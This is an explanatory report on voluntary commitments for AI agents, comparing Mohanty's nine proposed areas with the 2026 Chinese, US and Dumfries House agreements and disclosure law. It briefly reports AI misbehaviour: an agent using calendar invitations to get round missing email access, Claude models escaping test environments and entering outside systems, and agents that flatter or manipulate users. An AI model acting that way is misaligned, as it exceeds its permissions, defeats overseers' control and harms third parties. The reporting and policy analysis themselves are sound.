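# Voluntary commitments for AI agents: what companies could promise on disclosure, security, attribution, human oversight and loyalty to users

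## What is an AI agent, and what is a voluntary commitment?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. A tool is anything outside the AI model that the agent can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox, a database or a payment service. For example, a chatbot can explain a hospital bill, while an agent can log in to the insurer's website, compare the bill with the policy, write to the hospital and send the money.

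A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. AI companies have made several since 2023. These were drafted mostly with models in mind, meaning the trained systems that produce text or images, and with little thought for software that acts on a model's output.

Companies sell agents in several forms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 prominent products as of December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with access to tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five worked mainly through a web browser or directly on a computer or phone. The other 13 were business platforms on which firms set up agents for their own workflows.

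There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, focuses on what agents do and doesn't define them. To decide what to catalogue, Staufer and colleagues required that an agent be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, handle loosely worded requests, and do most of a task without help. They also left out single-purpose products such as legal-analysis agents, which a commitment on agents should surely cover.

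The wording of the definition affects which systems a commitment covers. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Mohanty quotes, describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight". A company that copied this phrase into a commitment could avoid the commitment by adding a confirmation button. The broader definition at the top of this section avoids this problem because it still covers an agent that stops to ask permission. Staufer and colleagues treat verbs like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, with no suggestion of human-like intentions, and that is the sensible way to read them.

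### The parts of an agent and the people around it

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A patient receives a hospital bill for $1,800 and believes it is too high. They ask an agent with access to their email, insurance portal and bank account to contest the bill and pay whatever they owe. The agent finds the bill in the patient's email, checks what the insurer has covered and finds a charge that the insurer should have paid. It writes to the hospital's billing office, reads the reply a few days later, works out the correct amount and transfers it. Each of the later questions, from notice to loyalty, concerns at least one of these steps.

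The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts of an agent. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Standing instructions in plain language set the agent's role and limits, and the patient's request is added to them. The agent also has a memory, which holds information from earlier steps or conversations, and a set of tools.

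The model can reach the bank account only through the ordinary software around it. It generates a request, such as a search of the mailbox for messages from the hospital. The software carries out the search and returns the result as text, and the model generates the next request, until the task is complete. Permissions, which let the agent read certain data or use certain tools, also belong in this software. A model without tools can at worst draft a foolish letter to the hospital, but one with permission to send mail and move money can send that letter along with a payment.

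For this reason IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much the agent can decide for itself about how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. The patient's agent has plenty of both, but the two don't always go together. An agent that can only read bank statements, but plans its own analysis of them, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. A program that follows a fixed procedure to pay the same invoice every month can move money but decides almost nothing.

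Four roles surround the agent:

- The developer builds the underlying model or the agent product. These may be different companies: Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents ran on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own service or business. In the example this could be a firm that sells help with medical bills.
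- The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, here the patient.
- A third party is a person or organisation that the agent deals with or affects but does not act for, such as the hospital and the clerk in its billing office.

One company can fill two roles, as when a developer sells its agent directly to the patient. The roles also depend on whose agent is being discussed. If the hospital uses its own agent to answer the complaint, the patient is a third party to that agent. A commitment that doesn't name the role it binds is likely to cause disagreement about who is responsible. Companies already disagree about this. Model developers told Mohanty that responsibility belongs close to where the action happens, which usually means with the deployer, while deployers replied that developers design the guardrails.

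### Why a promise about outputs does not cover actions

Chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output. Staufer and colleagues give the example of someone running malicious code that a model wrote. An agent can cause harm directly. Mohanty traces the difference to five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence and adaptability. Each feature leaves a gap in a promise that covers only what a model may generate.

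Autonomy means that the agent fills in what the user left unsaid. One expert Mohanty interviewed described telling an agent "I want to throw a party" and having it infer the reason, guest list and theme, then send invitations and buy supplies. Similarly, the patient who says "Pay what I owe" leaves the agent to decide how much that is. A rule against harmful content is irrelevant to whether the agent should accept the hospital's offer to settle at $1,400.

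An agent that uses tools can cause harm through the way it sends a message, even when the text is harmless. Mohanty recounts a case from a submission that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made to a US standards agency. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody has attacked the agent and it has stayed within its permissions, but it may have violated someone's privacy. A filter that checks for offensive or dangerous text would not flag the message.

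Mistakes build up when an agent acts in many steps. An industry leader told Mohanty that, as a rule of thumb, the risk is the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the exact chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. With a 1% chance of error per step, a task of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of at least one error, and a task of 100 steps about 63%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent (a misread bill spoils every step after it) and an agent may catch some of them. Still, they show how a developer could truthfully report that its model is right 99% of the time and sell an agent that often gets long tasks wrong.

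Mohanty uses "influence" to mean that agents change their surroundings directly, whereas earlier systems produced output for people to act on. One researcher he interviewed thinks an agent's risk depends mainly on its degree of influence. Some changes are also hard to undo. Mohanty mentions the instruction "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user may have meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, while the agent deletes every email that fits either. If a chatbot had only listed the wrong emails, the user could have corrected the list before losing anything.

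Adaptability is the most disputed of the five. Agents with memory carry context from one session to the next, and their behaviour can drift as it accumulates. One practitioner told Mohanty that humans remain "very much in charge" of how these systems develop; another maintained that agents already set their own goals. Even if the first is right, promises about an agent's behaviour are difficult to make, because the developer tests it before launch and it may change afterwards. A year later, the patient's agent may have stored a dozen occasions on which the patient approved a medical payment without reading it, and the launch tests are a poor guide to how it will handle the next one.

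Another of Mohanty's experts observed that a generative system can decline to provide an output, whereas guardrails for agents have to deal with tools, outside systems and actions already under way. Refusing partway through a task is not always safe. If an agent contests the bill and then stops without paying the undisputed part or telling the patient, the patient could owe a late fee.

### What makes a commitment voluntary

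A rule that an agent should ask the user before it pays out more than $500 could take several forms. A legislature could make it law, with a penalty for companies that ignored it. A standards body could publish a technical standard that specifies how the agent requests approval, how the payment service recognises that approval and what record is kept, but nobody would be obliged to follow it. A regulator could recommend the rule as guidance, as IMDA already does in general terms when it advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Or a company could adopt the rule as internal policy, which it could drop a month later.

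A company's internal rule becomes a voluntary commitment when the company promises the public that it will follow the rule. The two can be hard to tell apart because companies often publish their internal policies. Mohanty notes that Anthropic, Salesforce and Microsoft have all published principles for agents. A published policy counts as a commitment only if it makes a promise that outsiders can hold the company to, rather than just describing how the company currently works.

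Mohanty calls voluntary commitments "statements of intent" and leaves implementation to technical standards, because without standards each company would carry out the same principle in its own way. He still considers commitments the most pragmatic way to set baseline norms for agents while the technology moves fast and the industry disagrees, and he proposes nine areas for them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, grant that voluntary measures let companies try out different approaches and work across legal systems. But they warn that a company can stay out, sign and do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way nobody can verify. They add that signing can give the public the impression that something has changed.

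A promise does not become law just because a government takes part in the signing, and it is still voluntary in practice if breaking it has no known consequence. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document on independent audits and internal controls, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, the White House and the companies added deadlines, including one at the end of that month for hiring an external auditor. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding but added that nobody knows what would happen if a company missed one.

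### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first major set came from the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight promises. The companies would:

- test their models by attacking them (red-teaming)
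- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

This text mentions tool use once, as a subject red-teaming should consider. It doesn't address what an agent may do with a user's accounts. The promise about recognising AI content covers sound and images, so it doesn't apply to the email to the billing office. It might not apply to a phone call either, because the text exempts content that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

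The scope clause is narrower still. In July, the promises about models applied only to those more powerful than anything then on the market. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which made sense for companies behind the leaders. Under both versions, the duties to test and report arise when a company releases a new and stronger model. A company that connected a model already on sale to people's bank accounts would not have had to test it again, because it would not have released a new model. The September text does at least acknowledge that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role, which matters much more for agents.

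The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's binding executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments were never undone. The companies' record of honouring them is mixed.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further in one respect. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model or system if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments apply to "models or systems" and call for considering the context of deployment, so they could cover a very capable agent.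 But they are limited to the most advanced AI, and the frameworks to severe risks. An agent that overpays a hospital by $400 is unlikely to come near any such threshold, even if it does so for ten thousand patients. It was not until 2026 that Chinese firms signed the first industry pacts specific to agents.

### Three tests for a commitment

This reference applies three tests to a commitment: whether it is stated precisely, whether a company can keep it with present technology, and whether an outsider can check that the company has kept it. The tests are this reference's own, and no government or standards body has adopted them. The first and third are close to the advice of Wang and colleagues, who studied the White House promises and concluded that future ones should be precise, aimed at the right kind of company, and open to public verification. The second is needed for agents because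 nobody yet knows how to keep some of the most attractive promises.

If the maker of the patient's agent promised that "our agent handles your money responsibly," no one could tell what would break the promise. "Our agent will never pay an incorrect bill" is precise, but no company can guarantee it with a model that sometimes misreads documents. "Our agent will ask you before any payment over $500, and will keep a record of each request" is also precise, and a company can keep that promise using ordinary software around the model. Whether an outsider can check it depends on who can see the record.

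## Which commitments have been proposed, and which have companies made?

In March 2026, Mohanty proposed nine areas in which companies could make commitments about AI agents. He first interviewed 15 people at eleven organisations, including companies that would have to keep the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop models and agents, and Salesforce sells agents to businesses. The others were the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio, the messaging service Signal, the non-profit Partnership on AI, the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT and a startup called Carver Agents.

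Mohanty also drew on his own experience as lead writer of the Indian government's AI governance guidelines. The nine areas remain his own proposal. He doesn't explain how the interviews led to these areas and not to others, and he warns that taking part implies no endorsement. None of the eleven organisations is a hospital, a law firm or a consumer group, which matters for the last area on his list:

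- Disclosure of use: clear notice to users when an agent is involved, especially in high-risk or sensitive settings
- Privacy: user control over whether personal data trains an agent, and over which tools, databases and systems the agent can reach
- Security: secure design throughout an agent's life, and defences against malicious behaviour such as prompt injection (text placed in material that an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction)
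- Scope limitations: boundaries on what an agent may do, from acting alone to acting only on approval, which the user can adjust
- Human oversight: technical controls that let a person intervene and approve actions, above all in high-stakes decisions
- Reliability: constraints that make an agent decline a request when it is uncertain whether the response would be accurate
- Attribution: identification markers that link an agent's actions to a particular person or legal entity
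- Interoperability: common standards that let users switch easily between services
- Value alignment: mechanisms to keep an agent acting in its user's best interests, especially in healthcare, legal advice and finance

These areas are only topics, and a company would still have to write the promises. For example, "technical controls that enable humans to intervene" is not precise enough until the company specifies which actions the controls cover, which humans can intervene and how long the agent waits. Some areas also overlap. A limit on scope and a rule on human oversight can both lead to the same approval step, such as asking the patient before the agent pays more than $500.

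The wording leaves gaps too. Mohanty's disclosure area covers notice to users, but the patient already knows that an agent is at work, while the clerk in the hospital's billing office may not. Liability is missing, although Mohanty calls it the most contested issue in the field. Attribution would show whose agent sent the hospital $400 too much, but not who has to make up the loss. He also treats observability, a record of what an agent did and in what order, as a separate recommendation, so a company could adopt all nine areas without promising to keep a log.

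### The case for promises before rules

Mohanty's interviewees agreed that agents that affect "life, safety and livelihood" need extra safeguards, and that an agent should not buy a weapon for a minor. Beyond that, they disagreed about which guardrails to build and how. Companies tend to base such limits on their own values, which differ from company to company. Mohanty cites the different positions that Anthropic and OpenAI took on guardrails in their negotiations with the US Department of War in February 2026.

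This disagreement is a large part of his case for voluntary commitments, which frontier labs and major deployers can adopt before every dispute is settled. He admits the method's weakness and quotes a senior researcher who called it "trust me bro" rhetoric. But he argues that commitments have at least brought very different companies together, citing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced in February 2026.

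That evidence is thin. By Mohanty's own account, the New Delhi commitments concentrate on collecting information about AI's economic impact and offering AI in more languages. Both are worthwhile, but neither limits what an agent does, for example by requiring it to stop before it spends money.

His interviewees also gave reasons why companies might not coordinate. One technology executive blamed the fear of antitrust investigations. A startup founder pointed out that smaller deployers have no forum for discussing norms. Another thought it would take a high-profile security incident to bring companies together, which is roughly what happened in the United States six months later.

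### What developers had already written

Developers had been publishing their own ideas about agents for more than two years before Mohanty's paper. In December 2023, when few people had used an agent, Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They proposed seven practices:

- check that an agent is suitable for the task
- restrict its actions and require approval for some of them
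- give it cautious default behaviour
- make its activity legible to the user
- have another AI system monitor it
- make its actions attributable
- make sure that people can always shut it down

Approval, limits on action and attribution also appear in Mohanty's later table, and the check on suitability is close to his reliability area. The OpenAI paper includes two useful items that his table lacks, automatic monitoring and a reliable way to switch the agent off. Its seven practices do not include privacy or switching between services. The paper proposed these practices and left many questions open, and OpenAI did not promise in it to follow them itself.

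Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) is nearer to a commitment. It has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy across long interactions, and secure the agent against misuse and attack. Anthropic could illustrate them with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default could read a user's files but had to ask before changing anything. This limit was precise, and anyone with the product could test it. But it was a default setting in 2025, which the company could change without breaking a commitment.

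Mohanty lists two similar documents, Salesforce's guidelines for agents from October 2024 and Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the company's consumer AI and model-building division, added a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is not binding until the company adopts it. Each of these documents comes from a single company that can revise it at will. The agreements that companies signed in the autumn of 2026 are joint, so the other signatories would see if one company dropped its promise.

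### The Chinese convention on agents

The Chinese agreement is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. It began with guidelines known as the Implementation Opinions, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued on 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines cover technical foundations, safety, applications and industry growth, and list 19 possible uses for agents, from scientific research to public services.

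In the Opinions, the agencies call for a system of governance that combines existing regulations, clear red lines and "industry self-discipline and self-governance", as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. They also support tools that detect, block and reverse an agent's non-compliant behaviour, and mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A Chinese company whose agent handled hospital bills might therefore start with a voluntary promise and later face a mandatory standard.

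Industry supplied its part on 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reported that 20 bodies had drafted and published the Self-Discipline Convention on the Development of Agents. They include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu, Ant Group and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. (Chinese firms had signed a narrower pact on agents and personal information in July.) The convention has eight measures, which concern:

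- a system of trust for agents
- infrastructure to connect them
- interoperability
- security
- governance
- users' rights
- the use of agents across industries
- wide access to the technology

Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) gives the fullest account of the convention. On security, the signatories promise to set up risk assessment, monitoring, controls on behaviour and a circuit breaker that cuts an agent off when something abnormal happens. These measures are meant to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or running out of control, whether because of a technical fault or an attack. The convention also covers users' rights to know, to choose and to have final control over important matters. It addresses misuse of personal information, manipulation and agents that flatter their users too much, and it singles out children and older people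 for protection.

Some of these commitments are quite specific. For example, an engineer with access to a company's system could check whether it has a circuit breaker. Final control over "important matters" is harder to judge, because it's unclear whether a $1,400 payment to a hospital would count. Others commit the signatories to very little. They promise to make sure that agents obey laws and public morals, but companies already have to obey the law. They also promise to jointly resist using agents for online crime or for what Chinese critics call algorithmic exploitation, such as relentlessly monitoring couriers to squeeze more work out of them.

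The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped to draft the convention, presents it as a way of carrying out the Opinions' task of strengthening self-discipline, ITHome reported. The academy is a research institute under the same industry ministry that helped to issue the Opinions. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the convention, so it fits the definition of a voluntary commitment. But a Chinese firm that ignored it would be ignoring a request from its regulator, which is probably a stronger incentive to comply than any wording in the text. The signatories also declared that they would accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the press reports do not mention any way for the public to supervise them.

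### The American accord on frontier models

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came five weeks earlier, on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the document is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. It sets out four layers of control and audit for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the wording.

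The first layer is internal controls. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

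The hacking clause comes closest to covering agents, since a model needs tools to break into a system. Infosecurity Magazine connected the clause to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models escaped a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. These incidents are the sort of shock that Mohanty's interviewee had in mind. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is the kind of coordination that another of his interviewees thought antitrust fears were holding back.

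The clause has little effect on everyday agents, though. Suppose the patient's agent misreads the hospital's reply and pays the full $1,800. The accord doesn't cover this mistake, because the agent used a bank account the patient gave it access to, in the way the software allows, and so didn't access any system in an unintended way.

All four layers share a related weakness. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, and the accord's published wording sets no minimum. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show that the controls are adequate. If a developer intends its agent to pay bills without asking, an auditor could find that the controls work perfectly and have no reason to object.

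Much of the early praise came from people with a stake in the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He argued that several layers of audit and review should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington and a more independent source, also welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) judged it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

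The obvious criticism of the accord is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that turning the measures into law may make sense over time, and that they would carry them out regardless. The deadlines added in December at least make it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor.

### The Dumfries House Principles

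In Britain, King Charles III brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then worked out 10 principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that staff of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI worked on them alongside academics, public officials and people from charities.

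The ten headings cover AI in general, and none mentions agents. Several concern AI's value for human progress, the fair sharing of its benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, education and the environment. The headings most relevant to agents are that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", that power over it should not be unaccountable, and that "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Read strictly, the last would not cover a dispute over a hospital bill, because the stakes are not ultimate.

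The practical implications that accompany each principle have more substance. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Another is that children and vulnerable adults need protection from manipulation. The National quotes a line on liability: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This addresses the dispute between developers and deployers that Mohanty described, but both sides could accept the word "proportionate" and still claim that their own share is small.

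It isn't clear that any company has promised anything in these principles, because their headings take the form "AI should" and don't name who has to act. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes their purpose as framing human values and limits that people might use to judge their choices, not prescribing a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said it was up to engineers to put them into practice, and in particular to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

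Thesis9 makes the best case for the principles, which is that campaigners and journalists can quote them back at a company later. If a firm welcomed the principles and then removed every route to a human appeal, the contradiction would be easy to show because the right of appeal is concrete. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to be "honest by design". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks show companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

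### Which areas the agreements cover

The table below compares the three agreements with Mohanty's nine areas. "Explicit" means the agreement names a particular measure or right, and "general" means it addresses the subject without naming one. The marks for the Chinese convention and the Dumfries principles are based on published headings and press accounts, so "not reported" is weaker evidence of an omission than "silent", which appears only for the US accord.

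| Area | Chinese convention (November 2026) | US Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | General: users' right to know | Silent | General: "transparent by design" |
| Privacy | General: no misuse of personal information | Silent | Not reported |
| Security | Explicit: risk assessment, monitoring, circuit breaker | Explicit: no hacking or unintended access; silent on prompt injection | General: "safe by design" |
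| Scope limitations | General: clear authorisation of tasks | General: no unintended access to systems | Not reported |
| Human oversight | Explicit: user's final control over important matters | Silent on an agent's actions; the board oversees the company's controls | Explicit: appeal to a human in the most consequential decisions |
| Reliability | General: protection against technical faults | General: technology "behaves as intended" | General: "safe, honest" |
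| Attribution | General: division of responsibility between agents | Silent | General: shared responsibility for foreseeable harms |
| Interoperability | Explicit: common standards and open interfaces | Silent | Not reported |
| Value alignment | General: no manipulation or excessive flattery | General: monitoring of models' alignment | General: AI must serve human beings |

Security, reliability and value alignment recur in all three, though the three overlap less than the table suggests. Under the US accord, companies monitor their models' alignment alongside their capabilities. The Chinese signatories are concerned with agents that flatter or manipulate their users, which is closer to Mohanty's idea of an agent that acts in its user's best interests. None of the three contains an explicit duty of loyalty to the user.

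Two of the agreements explicitly include human oversight. Final control under the Chinese convention would let the patient stop a payment before the money leaves the account, while the Dumfries right of appeal would help only after a decision, for example if an insurer's agent had rejected the patient's claim. The documents also use "interoperability" differently. Mohanty wants users to be able to take their business elsewhere, while the Chinese signatories mainly want agents from different companies to work together. A company could easily make its agents work with those of other companies and still make it hard for customers to leave.

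The US accord does not cover five of the nine areas: disclosure, privacy, human oversight of an agent's actions, attribution and interoperability. These areas would matter most to the patient, the hospital clerk and anyone else who deals with an agent on an ordinary day. The omission makes sense because the accord is meant to stop very capable models from causing disasters, but it leaves the largest American developers without a joint promise on whether an agent must identify itself.

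However, the US accord, which covers the fewest areas, is the only one of the three with a reported role for an outside auditor, although an auditor's report need not be made public. Nobody checks compliance with the Dumfries principles. The Chinese signatories have offered supervision, but no procedure for it has been reported.

The lists of participants also have gaps. Microsoft and Amazon both sell agents and joined the talks on the Dumfries principles, but neither signed the US accord. Meta and xAI signed the accord, but Ditchley did not name either as a participant in the talks. Deployers are mostly missing from the Western lists. For example, the firm that sells help with medical bills chose its agent's tools and wrote the agent's instructions, but it has signed nothing, and a promise by the model's developer does not bind the firm.

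## Who should be told that an agent is involved, and when?

At least three groups might want to know that an agent is involved: the user, anyone the agent contacts, and anyone affected by a decision it helps to make. They need different information at different times. Mohanty's disclosure area and the Chinese convention's right to know both cover only users, leaving out people like the hospital's billing clerk.

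### What each notice would contain

Users don't always know that an agent is doing the work. A firm that sells help with medical bills may have switched from employees to an agent since last year without changing its web page. Before a patient hands over access to their email and bank account, the firm should tell them that an AI system will handle the case, what it may do without asking, and how to reach a human employee. The firm should also remind them that an AI system is involved when the agent asks them to authorise a payment or reports a result. Otherwise they may assume that somebody at the firm has checked the figures.

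At the start of the call or email, the clerk needs to know that an AI is making contact, which patient it acts for, whether it can make a binding agreement or has to go back to the patient, and how to reach the patient. The clerk doesn't need to know the most the agent can agree to pay. If the agent announced that it could settle for anything up to $1,400, the hospital would have little reason to accept less.

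People affected by a decision may never interact with the agent involved. Suppose the patient's insurer uses an agent to review claims, and the agent recommends refusing to cover a charge. Before deciding, the insurer should tell the patient that an automated tool will influence the decision. If it refuses to cover the charge, it should explain what part the tool played and how to ask for a person to review the decision.

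### Naming the party behind the agent

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a good reason for an AI agent to name its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that when a human agent with authority to make a deal names the person they represent, the contract is between that person and the third party. If the agent conceals that person, the third party may treat the agent as the buyer and sue for payment. Human agents therefore have a strong reason to disclose whom they represent. Software can't pay damages, so a hospital that agreed to a payment plan with the AI agent of an unidentified patient might have nobody to collect from.

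Online shopping largely avoids the problem because the seller asks for a card or an account, which identifies a buyer or at least a bank that will pay. Riedl and Desai see more danger where an agent can negotiate or make promises before anyone checks who is behind it. A dishonest user could have the agent strike a risky bargain, then disappear if it turned out badly. Bots that book restaurant tables for resale already cause a similar problem, because the restaurant loses touch with its customers and has no one to pursue when nobody turns up. The same restaurant might welcome an agent acting for a regular customer, but it needs the name of the person behind each agent to tell the two apart.

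A company could sensibly promise that its agent will identify itself as an AI at first contact, and name its user before it discusses a private account or makes an agreement. A patient who wants three hospitals to quote a price for a scan has no reason to identify themselves to all three. But in the dispute over the $1,800 bill, the clerk needs the patient's name from the start, because the clerk shouldn't discuss the account with a stranger.

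### What the law already requires

A voluntary promise adds something only where it goes beyond the law. In the European Union, the main provision is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act. But the Omnibus left the duty to disclose interactive AI on its original timetable, according to *You talkin to me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Its only change to Article 50 was to give makers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as AI-generated.

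Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is roughly what other sections call a developer, but the term also covers a firm that modifies another company's system and offers it under its own name. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the patient has no duties under it, but the company that made the patient's agent is not exempt.

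The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will meet should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person, including someone who represents an organisation, as a billing clerk does. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting.

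Companies can choose the form of the notice, within limits. The European Commission accepts a label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and invisible watermarks. Providers may skip the notice only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A large company that violates the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

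These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The article itself requires notice that the system is an AI, but the duty to name the user comes from the Commission's reading. A company that promised to name the user would therefore remove some doubt even in Europe. A separate article requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules for fields such as employment, education and essential services apply only from 2 December 2027.

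The position in the United States is patchier. The federal ban on deceptive business practices requires notice only when a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what a consumer does, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Several states have added rules of their own:

| State | When the duty applies | When the notice is due |
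|---|---|---|
| Maine | A business uses a bot that a consumer could reasonably take for a human | No time specified |
| New Jersey | Someone uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate | At the start |
| California | Someone uses a bot online, intending to mislead people about what it is, to bring about a sale or influence a vote | No time specified |
| Utah | A seller uses generative AI with a consumer, or a member of a regulated profession uses it in a high-risk interaction | When the consumer asks; at the start for regulated professions |
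| Colorado | An automated tool materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer | Before the tool influences the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |

Colorado's new law replaced the state's broader AI Act before that Act took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The law comes closest to requiring the notice that the patient would want from the insurer. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* adds that the later explanation must describe the tool's role in plain language and set out the consumer's rights.

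The other four laws mainly protect people from bots that businesses use on them. If the hospital used its own agent to call the patient, Maine's law would probably require the hospital to disclose that. When the patient's agent calls the hospital, none of the four clearly applies. The clerk isn't a consumer, nobody is selling merchandise, and the patient isn't trying to trick anyone into a purchase. A California bill, AB 410, would have come much closer to covering that call. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required bots to disclose what they are before interacting with another person, to answer truthfully when asked, and not to pose as human. A committee shelved the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025). For now, a voluntary promise to tell people when an agent is contacting them would therefore add more in the United States than in Europe.

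### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent drafts an email to the hospital, and the patient reads it, changes a sentence and presses send. The European Commission would not require a notice, because the patient has properly reviewed the message and is the one corresponding with the clerk. That seems right, as the patient has taken responsibility for the words, much as an executive does for a letter that a secretary drafted. But the Commission also warns companies not to avoid the rule by relying on the mere possibility of human review. An agent that displays a draft for a minute and sends it unless the patient objects should label the email. A commitment could require a label unless the user opened the message and sent it themselves, which software can record.

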